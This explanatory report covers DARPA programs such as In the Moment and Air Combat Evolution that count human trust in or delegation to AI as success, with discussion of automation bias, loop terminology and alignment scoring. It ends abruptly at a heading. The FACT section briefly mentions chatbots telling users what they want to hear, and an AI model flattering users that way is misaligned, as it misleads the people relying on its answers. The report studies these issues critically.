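# Defense research programs that count success as increased human delegation to AI

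## What is delegation to a machine, and when is it appropriate?

Delegating to a machine means letting it make decisions without a person approving each one. Examples include an autopilot holding altitude and an air-defense battery in automatic mode. Armed forces now fund research into software that could take over harder decisions, such as which of several casualties to treat first. Some of these programs count it as success when people use the machine more or become more willing to delegate such decisions to it. The public record is fullest for the United States, where much of the work runs through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

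Delegating more to a machine is a gain only where the machine decides better than whoever would otherwise decide. The terms for judging this come mostly from management research and the study of automation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, something a human operator used to do. Under this definition, what counts as automation changes with technology and habits.

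### Trust, reliance and delegation

Researchers distinguish trusting a machine from using it, though in everyday speech the two are much the same. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another" in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. In one of its examples, a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account. The supervisor takes on risk only when the employee gets the account, not by being willing to hand it over. In the model, a person takes such a step only if their trust in the other party is greater than the risk they perceive. A supervisor may therefore give an employee a small account but keep a large one, even if their trust in the employee never changes.

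That definition applies to a party who seems to act with a will of their own, so it fits an employee better than a radar. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in automation depends on what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose).

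Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Beliefs about the machine shape that attitude, which shapes an intention to use the machine, and the intention becomes behavior if circumstances allow. The behavior is reliance, which means acting on the machine's output, either by accepting its advice or by leaving it in charge. Mayer defines trust as a "willingness," which Lee and See class as an intention, one step after attitude. Both papers distinguish trust from the act that may follow it.

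In practice, people's trust in a machine and their use of it often differ widely. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Mayer and colleagues note that people will cooperate with someone they do not trust if they lack an alternative, and a soldier whose unit has only one targeting system is in that position. We can therefore learn little about trust by counting users. A trusting disposition also does not reliably lead to careless use. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman of people who had scored high or low on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers only 18.7%.

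Delegation is narrower than reliance. A doctor who reads a program's suggestion, agrees and signs the prescription has relied on the program without delegating to it. A hospital that lets the program issue prescriptions by itself has delegated the decision for a whole class of patients before anyone has seen them.

DARPA combines some of these terms. *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the Defense Sciences Office's call for proposals for a program on battlefield triage, borrowed Mayer's definition of trust and then narrowed it to a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Lee and See had warned against combining terms this way, because researchers who treat trust as an intention or a behavior can mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for the effects of trust. For example, a medic might be willing to hand triage to an algorithm because of exhaustion rather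 than trust.

### Four outcomes

When a machine gives a person advice, the advice may be right or wrong, and the person may follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, if a better decision was available | Correct rejection |

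The table sorts results after the fact, but appropriate reliance depends on what a person could have known beforehand. It means relying on the machine when that gives a better expected result than the alternative, and not otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, a machine advises a person on 100 cases. In 80 of them its sensors work normally and it is right 95% of the time. In the other 20 an enemy is jamming the sensors and it is right half the time. The person working alone is right 80% of the time in either condition. On average, always following the machine gets 86 cases right, always ignoring it gets 80, and following it only when the sensors are clear gets 92. The third policy still means following four wrong recommendations and rejecting ten right ones, but it is the best available because the person can't identify those cases in advance. A program that rewarded use alone would rank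 it below always following the machine, because it uses the machine in only 80% of cases.

The example counts all errors equally, but real errors differ in severity. If following a bad recommendation means shooting down a friendly aircraft, it can be better for a human to decide even where the machine makes fewer mistakes.

Lee and See have terms for what the successful person in the example does. Calibration is the match between trust and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a good machine and a bad one almost equally. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. The person who always follows the machine may judge its average accuracy perfectly and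 still lose six cases in every hundred because their trust lacks specificity.

The comparison also depends on who else could make the decision. The Defense Sciences Office imagined, as one use for its triage research, helping a small unit whose members have little medical training. The alternative to the algorithm there is the judgment of a soldier who has no surgeon to ask, so an algorithm that would be a poor choice in a hospital might be a good one in the field.

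Delegation removes the right-hand column of the table, because once nobody reviews individual cases, every recommendation becomes an action, including the wrong ones. Whether delegation is appropriate must then be judged earlier, when someone decides which cases to hand over and under what conditions to take them back.

### Misuse and disuse

Human-factors researchers named these failures long before the current wave of AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Misuse leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They found that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often occur because designers ignored how rare the danger was when setting the alarm's sensitivity.

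Another example with invented figures shows how easily this happens. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real danger, and an alarm catches 99% of real dangers but also sounds in 5% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 real dangers and 4,995 times for nothing, so about one alarm in 51 is real. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right 98% of the time that it sounds, but will miss those 99 dangers. The operator's low opinion of each alarm is accurate, so it would be unfair to blame irrational distrust.

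Relying too much on a machine and relying on it too little can both lead to deaths. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of thirty years of research, gives medical examples of both. Operators relied heavily on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, and this allowed software failures to cause severe harm. The review treats the case as a warning about lethal risk when nobody verifies independently. In an example of disuse, clinicians flooded with unspecific medication warnings override many of them, and researchers have linked this to prescribing errors and harm to patients. Over-reliance may get more attention partly because the Therac-25 is a traceable failure, while the evidence for disuse is a statistical link. Wong and colleagues conclude that maximizing trust is not always beneficial.

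Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so whoever decided what to automate may be partly responsible for what looks like an operator's failing.

### Automation bias, complacency and misreading

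Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, as when a doctor prescribes the dose that the software proposes although the patient's chart rules it out. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor does not check for a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning. Both belong in the over-reliance cell of the table, provided that the lack of a warning counts as advice that all is well.

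People make errors of commission in different ways. Some skip the check. Others check, find information that contradicts the machine, and discount it. Still others look directly at the contradictory information without taking it in. Making the information easier to reach helps only the people who skipped the check.

Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that one assumes to be working. For years, researchers typically studied it separately from automation bias, which affects decisions rather than monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This is a problem for anyone who buys automation to free people for other work, because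 that work can draw their attention away from monitoring the machine.

Misreading a display is different from automation bias. An operator who reads 130 when the screen correctly shows 180 has neither followed nor rejected the machine's output, so the mistake does not fit in the four-outcome table, and more skepticism about the machine would not have prevented it. The two can be hard to tell apart after an accident, but the distinction matters because a clearer screen may prevent misreadings and still do nothing for an operator who never questions what the screen shows.

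### In, on and off the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in a decision by their position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes each action and a person must approve it before it happens. A human on the loop supervises while the machine acts, and can step in to stop it. With a human off the loop, no person approves or supervises the individual decision. Delegation covers the last two arrangements, because in both the machine acts without case-by-case approval.

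These terms describe how an organization has set things up, and actual behavior can differ from the design. A person in the loop who approves every proposal within a second is making the decisions only formally. A supervisor on the loop can veto an action only if there is time. If the machine acts within two seconds and a person needs ten to understand the situation, the human is effectively off the loop. The typical errors also differ. Someone approving proposals mainly risks errors of commission, while someone supervising risks complacency. With the human off the loop, no person is involved in the individual decision to make either mistake, and the human judgment that matters is the earlier decision to delegate.

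The Defense Sciences Office wanted algorithms for its triage program that could take over decisions with the human off the loop. It excluded any approach that needed a person in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions, whether in the program's tests or in operational use. People would still tune the algorithm beforehand, and the office expected that the commander of a combat hospital would probably be responsible for an autonomous system's decisions there.

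### How a defense research program runs

DARPA posted the solicitation for the triage program on March 14, 2022, and gave outside teams, which it calls performers, until May 17 to submit full proposals. It divided the work into four technical areas, each with its own contracts. One is measuring how trusted human decision-makers differ, for instance in their appetite for risk. The others are developing algorithms that reproduce those traits, testing the results of both, and addressing military policy, law and ethics. DARPA expected to fund two teams each for measurement and algorithms, and one each for testing and policy. To prevent a conflict of interest, it barred the testing team from also holding a contract in either of the areas being tested.

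The announcement also sets numerical targets, which use two terms. Delegation preference is the share of choices in which people would hand a decision to one decision-maker rather than another. An alignment score measures, nominally from 0 to 1, how closely an algorithm's choices match the way a person or group decides.

| What the program measures | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|
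| Triage professionals' delegation preference for an aligned algorithm over a baseline algorithm | 60% | 85% |
| Correlation between the alignment score and people's own ratings of their trust | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| How closely teams can tune an algorithm to human traits | Within the largest cluster in a group | Within one individual's traits |

Elsewhere in the same document, the Phase 2 delegation target is 80%. DARPA labeled the targets preliminary, invited the testing team to propose alternatives and kept the final say over any change.

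None of these targets measures whether the algorithm's decisions were right, because DARPA chose triage as a field in which trusted experts disagree and, in its view, no right answer exists. Without a right answer, nobody can fill in the four-outcome table. The agency needed another basis for deciding whether to deploy such a system, and it proposed using how closely the algorithm resembles people whom others already trust.

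Phase 1 lasts 24 months and covers small units far from a hospital. Phase 2, an 18-month contract option, covers mass casualties. A possible 12-month third phase depends on funding, results and a government partner that wants the technology. In Phase 1, the testing team must settle the measures by month 12, hold a dry run by month 16 and finish the final evaluation by month 19. At about month 21, DARPA decides team by team whether to continue funding. That decision depends on "successful performance" and available funds, which leaves DARPA some discretion, but each team has at most 19 months to produce the results DARPA will judge.

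## Which defense programs aim to raise trust or delegation?

A few American programs have explicitly aimed to get people to trust AI more or delegate more to it. DARPA's triage program, *In the Moment*, is the clearest case because it sets a numerical target for delegation. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA program on AI that flies fighter jets, aimed both to increase pilots' trust and to calibrate it. Other programs have sought only trust that matches what a machine can do, and some have measured something else, such as how well software resists attack.

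| DARPA program | Subject | Stated aim | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Moment | Battlefield triage | A higher delegation preference for aligned algorithms | More delegation |
| Air Combat Evolution (ACE) | Dogfighting | To measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust | More trust, and calibrated trust |
| Explainable AI | Software that gives reasons for its outputs | Users who understand the software and trust it appropriately | Calibrated trust |
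| Competency-Aware Machine Learning | Software that reports its own limits | People who know when the machine is out of its depth | Calibrated trust |
| Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) | Conversations with AI | Less over-trust | Calibrated trust |
| OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) | Drone swarms | Small units that can direct 250 or more vehicles | Scale |
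| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception | Attacks on machine learning | Software that is hard to fool | Robustness |

### What ACE set out to do

DARPA launched ACE in May 2019 to automate dogfights, which are fights between aircraft within sight of each other. The agency expected real dogfights to be rare, but as it explained in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), it wanted to give pilots confidence that AI can "handle a high-end fight", so that they would entrust combat tasks to uncrewed aircraft. Dogfights also suited testing because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the aircraft's physical limits restrict what either side can do.

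In DARPA's public description of the program, *ACE*, a human may set the overall strategy, choose the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handles the maneuvers and the tactics of each engagement. The pilot becomes a "mission commander" who directs several uncrewed aircraft at once and delegates the flying, since nobody approves each turn.

Under ACE, DARPA planned to both "calibrate" and "increase" trust. These goals are compatible only when pilots trust the AI less than its performance justifies, because calibrating a pilot who trusts it too much means lowering that trust. When the program launched, DARPA acknowledged that no AI could yet outfly a human in a real dogfight. Pilots who doubted the software were therefore right, and it had to improve before more trust would be appropriate.

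The AI improved quickly, at least in simulation. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who ran ACE when it began, described the AlphaDogfight Trials in a 2022 talk, *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*. Eight contractor teams competed, and the best AI then beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. Javorsek attributed the win to better aiming and decision-making.

Javorsek said in 2019 that ACE's fights would become harder and more realistic only after human pilots were confident in the algorithms. This is a sensible safeguard, because instructor pilots riding in the aircraft can notice bad flying that a score would not reflect. But it also gave everyone working on ACE a reason to want confident pilots, whether or not the confidence was justified. In a New Yorker article that Low (2022) reposted, Sue Halpern reported that DARPA had enlisted three dozen research centers and companies,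 each working either on getting the plane to fly and fight or on getting pilots to trust the AI "enough to use it".

### How ACE measured trust

SoarTech, the contractor responsible for trust, described a more careful goal than the one in DARPA's headline. The company, which builds autonomous systems, said it would measure a pilot's trust, compare it with the AI's capability and adjust the trust to match.

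Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, explained SoarTech's method for dogfights. It starts from a definition by two other researchers, Okamura and Yamada, which uses three probabilities. Call the AI's real chance of succeeding at a task A, the pilot's own chance of succeeding by hand M, and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance T. Then:

- over-trust means T > M > A: the pilot thinks the AI is better, but the pilot is better;
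- under-trust means T < M < A: the pilot thinks they are better, but the AI is better.

Suppose a pilot would win 70% of fights by hand. If the AI would win 60% and the pilot believes it would win 80%, the pilot over-trusts it and will hand over fights that they should keep. If the AI would win 80% and the pilot believes it would win 95%, Lee and See would call this overtrust. Under the definition Taylor used, it doesn't count as overtrust, because handing over the fight is still the better choice. That definition therefore tracks appropriate reliance more closely than accurate belief. The pilot's error may still matter later. If bad conditions cut the AI's chances to 60% and the pilot lowers their estimate by the same 20 points, to 75%, they will leave the AI in charge when they should take over.

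Taylor proposed estimating T during a flight from physiological signs, such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements, and from behavior, such as how often pilots take control and how much attention they give to other tasks. All of these measures are indirect. A pilot's heart may race because the AI is frightening or because the aircraft is turning hard, and a pilot who seldom checks on the AI may trust it or may be too busy to look.

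The program dealt with part of this problem by deliberately giving pilots other work. In the test Javorsek described, pilots carried out a mission commander's task while their aircraft fought a partly automated dogfight, and an eye tracker on the helmet recorded how they divided their attention. The test resembles the job ACE planned for pilots, and it catches lapses that a questionnaire after landing would miss. However, the eye-tracking data are the same whether a pilot looks away from a good AI or a bad one, so researchers also need A to tell the two cases apart.

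SoarTech planned to estimate A by having a third party rate the AI from its past performance in similar situations. The pilot's headset would display the result, for example as a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reported that this estimate was hard to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable. Pilots did find another indicator useful, which showed whether the AI classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, though some wanted to see it only when the AI was on the defensive. The AI revised its assessments several times a second, so the display had to slow them down for a person to follow.

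Taylor also concluded that a system for calibrating trust must sometimes tell the pilot to trust the AI less, and called this counterintuitive. In a program that counted only increases in trust as success, such a reduction would look like failure.

ACE also helped fund an experiment in real aircraft. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots fly live combat maneuvers while doing other combat tasks, with and without a system that guided their attention. With the system, the pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more, and had a lower mental workload. The better performance and lower workload are useful in themselves, but the rise in trust is harder to interpret. The researchers only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft, so the experiment could not show whether the pilots' trust matched the abilities of a real dogfighting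 AI.

Javorsek suggested another measure, hours of flight per disengagement, where a disengagement is when the human takes over. He borrowed it from self-driving car companies, which count miles. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The Air Force had one or two test aircraft, and he wanted to turn whole squadrons into test aircraft with pilots supervising on the loop, a stage he thought the military was skipping. Hours per disengagement will rise as the AI improves, but also if the supervising pilots stop paying attention and fail to take over when they should. Javorsek seems to have seen part of this problem, since he noted that miles alone are not enough and that operators must be engaged.

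Researchers outside ACE have continued this line of work. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people, half of them military pilots, use an F-16 simulator to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defenses. A display gave each suspected target a confidence score, and participants had orders to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some scores wrong, so that a decoy could pass for a real target. Participants could check a score against data from each aircraft's sensors.

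This design can distinguish trust from appropriate trust because it includes wrong advice and a way to detect it. But the researchers' outcomes for "doing the right thing" include the percentage of recommendations that participants followed, as well as their accuracy in classifying targets. These two measures conflict when a recommendation is wrong, because a participant who follows it and attacks the decoy raises compliance but lowers accuracy.

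### The F-16 flights of 2023

ACE's best-known result came in September 2023, when AI software flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that engineers sometimes revised the flight software within a day and that the aircraft never broke the human norms for safe flight. Safety pilots aboard the VISTA could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

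The flights were good evidence that the software could fly a real jet close to another one without breaking the rules, which had been a serious obstacle. They were weaker evidence about rare failures. For example, a hypothetical run of 20 independent flights without a disengagement couldn't rule out a failure rate close to 14%, because an AI that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of producing that record.

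Officials withheld the AI's win-loss record for national security reasons. Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE by then, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. That is fair if the question is safety. But whether a pilot should hand over a dogfight depends on whether the AI fights better than the pilot, and outsiders can't judge that without the results.

The flights also did little to test the kind of trust ACE was about. A safety pilot watches the AI and is ready to take over, while ACE's mission commander is supposed to be busy with something else. Hefron said that dogfights with a human and an AI working as a team were still to come. James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, added that an aircraft controlled by machine learning had no path to flight certification.

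In 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the VISTA for an hour while the AI maneuvered against a human pilot, sometimes within 1,000 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that Kendall said afterward he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. A program that measured its success by trust could have counted the flight as a success, but an hour of skillful maneuvering shows little about how the software would choose when to fire, and ACE leaves the choice of target and weapon to humans. In Lee and See's terms, Kendall's trust lacked specificity, because he extended it from a function he had watched to one he had not.

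### Programs that seek calibrated trust

DARPA's Explainable AI program tried to build trust by helping people understand AI systems. Much modern AI gives an answer without a usable reason, so a person has little basis for deciding when to rely on it. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the program's three lines of work. Researchers developed machine-learning methods that are easier to explain, designed interfaces to present the explanations, and studied what people need psychologically from an explanation.

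Konaev and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether explanations raise trust. In a Pentagon research effort separate from Explainable AI, people worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanies a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot best when it displayed its intentions, its reasoning and the likely outcome. Their trust fell when it made mistakes, and the displays did not reduce the drop. In another study, which used a reconnaissance robot, explanations had no significant effect on trust when the robot was reliable.

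These results would be disappointing for a program meant to increase trust. For a program meant to calibrate trust, the first result may be encouraging, because people's trust should fall when a robot makes mistakes, and an explanation that prevented this could do harm. Trust could still have fallen too much or too little.

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning program sought systems that monitor their own performance as conditions such as weather and light change, and tell their human partners when they might fail. Although its announcement, reprinted in I-Connect007's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*, says that machines' silence about their own competence "reduces trust", the method would lower trust whenever a machine reported that it was in unfamiliar conditions. ACE also combines a call for more trust with a method that can lower it, which suggests that the word "trust"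 in a program's announcement is a poor guide to what its researchers will measure.

Of these programs, DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) departs furthest from the goal of raising trust. It starts from the observation that companies have a commercial incentive to make chatbots easy to use, and that people may then accept their answers uncritically. The program sought ways to slow high-stakes conversations at the right moment by adding what it calls friction. The AI might ask whether the user has explored other options, or list its own assumptions and ask whether they are valid. To choose when to interrupt, it must estimate what each side is assuming and what a proposed action could lead to. Constant interruptions would teach people to click past the questions.

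*BECAREFUL*, a FACT project, aims to reduce over-reliance on false information from AI, including errors caused by a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the project, argues that conversations without friction encourage uncritical reliance. User satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether friction helps, because a well-timed question can annoy a user and still prevent a mistake. A more direct test would count how often people accept wrong answers with and without friction, and how often friction leads them to reject right ones.

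### Programs that measure something else

DARPA's OFFSET program aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones and ground robots in cities. The natural metric for such a program is the number of vehicles each operator can direct, which does not measure trust.

A high ratio of vehicles to operators can force people to delegate. If one operator supervises 100 vehicles and each makes an important decision every ten minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision, provided they do nothing else. At 250 vehicles, they have 2.4 seconds. Past some point, nobody can review individual decisions, so a program that measures success by this ratio can reward delegation even if nobody has considered whether it is wise.

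Other programs focus only on the machine. Konaev and colleagues list Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception and Assured Autonomy among DARPA's efforts to make systems that behave reliably and withstand attack. They found that defense research tended to "build trust into the system" and paid less attention to how people respond to it. A more reliable machine deserves more trust, but people may still trust it too much or too little.

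### How common is the practice?

The best available count is an old one, from *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020). They searched the 2020 budget documents of DARPA and the armed services for words connected with autonomy and AI. Of 2,312 research components, the smallest units in those documents, they classified 789 as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the autonomy components (2.3%) and 11 of the AI components (3.8%). Some components are in both groups, so the counts can't be added together.

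CSET treated the low numbers as a gap and recommended more research on trust. Judging by these numbers, trust was a minor theme in the military's research portfolio, and programs that set out to raise it would be a subset of a small group. The count could miss projects that seek more reliance without using the word "trust". CSET noted that many descriptions used related words, such as "reliability" and "transparency". The count could also include projects that mention trust in order to warn against too much of it. Budget descriptions are short, and the search covered only research, leaving out the later stages in which the military develops and buys equipment.

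The count also predates both In the Moment and FACT, and there appears to be no comparable count for a later year. The Pentagon has since asked companies for new tools to evaluate how much troops trust AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. Such tools could serve programs that aim to increase trust as well as those that aim to calibrate it.

At least two prominent DARPA programs have publicly sought more trust or delegation. Of the seven programs in the table, only In the Moment has a known numerical target for it. In ACE, the contractor responsible for trust worked on calibrating it. The evidence doesn't show that American defense research as a whole judges itself by how much people trust or delegate to AI, and these programs can't show what other countries do.

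## How did DARPA's In the Moment program turn delegation into a score?

In the Moment scores an algorithm by how often medical personnel would rather hand triage decisions to it than to another algorithm. To get this score, researchers measure how a person makes hard choices, tune software to choose the same way, and show its decisions to people who don't know what made them.

The approach comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or tumor ends, so there may be no agreed outline to check a computer's against. Researchers instead compare the computer's outline with the range of outlines experts draw. If it falls within that range over many trials, they rate the computer as comparable to a human. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposes doing the same with decisions, by checking where an algorithm's choices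 fall among those of trusted experts.

The analogy is imperfect because a tumor has a real edge, and an outline near the middle of the experts' outlines is probably close to it. If triage has no right answer, as DARPA assumed, a decision near the middle of the experts' decisions is only typical of what experts choose.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the teams. Raytheon BBN and SoarTech, which also worked on trust for ACE, would measure how people decide. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms, and the contractor CACI would run the tests. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses took on policy and ethics.

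### Attributes and probes

A decision-maker attribute is a trait that affects which outcomes a person prefers or how they reach a decision. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used six such attributes, drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

| Attribute | What a person with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when that seems to waste time or effort |
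| Fairness | Treat patients alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion | Accept a somewhat worse average result in return for less uncertainty |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient rather than switch to a new one |
| Moral desert | Favor patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries |
| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even if that means withholding care from some |

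Researchers infer these traits from answers to probes, questions that usually force a choice between a few options. In one probe, six casualties reach a field hospital where a medic has one inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients and leave three to the assistant, which gives the first three a high chance of survival and the others a low one. Alternatively, they can treat all six together, which gives everyone a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first option high risk aversion.

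Another researcher might have labeled this choice the other way. Suppose splitting the patients gives three of them a 90% chance of survival and the other three a 30% chance, while not splitting them gives all six a 60% chance. Either way, 3.6 patients survive on average. Assuming each patient's survival is independent, the number of survivors varies less if the medic splits them (a variance of 0.90 against 1.44), so splitting is the cautious choice for someone who counts survivors. A medic who doesn't want to leave anyone with poor odds would call the other choice cautious. The person who wrote each scenario assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them, but a medic who reads the choice differently will still get the wrong profile.

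DARPA wanted to describe groups as well as individuals. Its solicitation defines a reference distribution, which records how common each combination of attributes is among trusted experts. The Defense Sciences Office expected perhaps three to five experts to take part in the program's evaluations, and did not expect them to agree. A group that small can show that experts differ, but it is poor evidence of how common each view is in the profession.

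SoarTech also described each person by a distribution. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) studied two attributes in most depth: how strongly a medic prioritizes saving the most lives, and how strongly they favor patients who are likely to function well afterward. A medic who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes choose differently, and a distribution records both kinds of choice.

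Cohn and colleagues estimated that this required 30 to 50 probes, or questions, per person in each scenario. They used fewer and filled the gaps with kernel density estimation, which places a small hump at each answer's position on the scale and adds the humps together to form a smooth curve, even when there are few answers. After a trial with about 12 probes per attribute, the researchers concluded that this was too few for a detailed profile.

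### The alignment score

The alignment score compares an algorithm's profile with a person's or a group's. DARPA let each team devise its own formula, and SoarTech's uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution predicts another, so the formula measures how far each profile is from the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that do not overlap. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score on the scale DARPA intended.

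In a simplified example with invented numbers, a medic facing a series of two-way choices takes the option that saves more lives 80% of the time. An algorithm that does so 60% of the time scores 0.97. One that does so only 20% of the time still scores 0.72, even though it reverses the medic's preference. The score is therefore not a percentage of agreement, and an algorithm with the opposite priorities can receive a score that looks high.

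Comparing distributions also ignores which choice was made in which case. Suppose the algorithm and the medic each choose to save more lives in 80 cases out of 100, but make their 20 exceptions in different cases. The algorithm would score a perfect 1 but disagree with the medic in 40 cases. The Defense Sciences Office had asked for algorithms that show the same attributes as trusted humans in the same contexts, which is a stricter requirement.

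SoarTech described each target profile with a distribution because single numbers had worked poorly in an early internal test. With single numbers, the scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5, even for algorithms that the researchers had built to match. Distributions spread the scores out enough to distinguish good matches from bad ones.

### Tuning the algorithm

Hu and colleagues tuned language models without retraining them. They wrote instructions that define an attribute and describe how someone high or low in it behaves, then added the relevant instructions to the model's prompt.

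They also devised a voting method called weighted self-consistency. To make a model act fairly, for example, they asked it the same question five times with instructions for high fairness and five times with instructions for low fairness. Each high-fairness answer counts as a vote for the option chosen, and each low-fairness answer counts as a vote against it. Suppose option A wins 3–2 under the high-fairness instructions but wins 4–1 under the low-fairness instructions. A's total is −1 and B's is +1, so the system picks B. The method favors the option that the high-fairness instructions make more likely, and discounts one that the model would choose regardless.

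Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, performed best in tests on 62 scenarios. When the target was a low level of an attribute, it chose the matching option 50.6% of the time without tuning, 76.1% with instructions, and 86.4% with both instructions and voting. For high levels, the figures were 49.4%, 79.6% and 83.0%.

The untuned model scores about 50% on average because the high and low targets require opposite answers. The test therefore measures how well researchers can steer a model in either direction. A model that always treated patients fairly would be right when the target was high fairness and wrong when it was low, so it would score 50% on that attribute, the same as a model that guessed.

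*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of steering. A car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. The untuned model treats the thief first because of those injuries. When the researchers tune the same model to high moral desert, it first treats the person who tried to stop the thief, on the ground that this person has more "moral merit".

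Kitware later changed the model's role. The model now rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the target profile, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. People can inspect the ratings to find out whether a strange decision came from a bad rating or from the target itself. Parallax retrieved past decisions that decision-makers with a similar profile had made in similar medical situations, and adapted them.

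### The blinded choice and its targets

In the design DARPA published in 2022, triage professionals would read responses from three decision-makers without knowing which was which: an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm with no knowledge of the attributes, and a human expert. Matt Turek, who then managed the program, said the professionals might be asked "which decision-maker would they delegate to".

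The baseline could be the aligned algorithm with its attributes switched off. As with a placebo in a drug trial, any difference in preference should then come from the alignment. The human expert was included to test whether professionals preferred human decisions in general.

The Phase 1 target of 60% was modest, since indifference between the two algorithms would give a preference of 50%. The solicitation gives two figures for Phase 2, 80% and 85%, and Kitware uses the higher. According to a footnote in the solicitation, these goals were motivated by research on the performance of triage nurses, and the works it cites are about how accurately nurses triage patients. DARPA thus based a preference target on studies of accuracy, which assume that some triage decisions are right and others wrong.

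To test whether alignment scores predict trust, the program set a target for their correlation with rated trust, at first 0.3 and later 0.5. The Defense Sciences Office considers 0.3 a medium correlation for measures of trust and 0.5 a strong one.

In 2022, DARPA proposed aligning algorithms with trusted experts and then asking professionals whether they would delegate to those algorithms. In the main experiments, researchers instead measured each participant's own attributes and tested whether participants preferred an algorithm whose attributes matched their own.

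### From no effect to 85%

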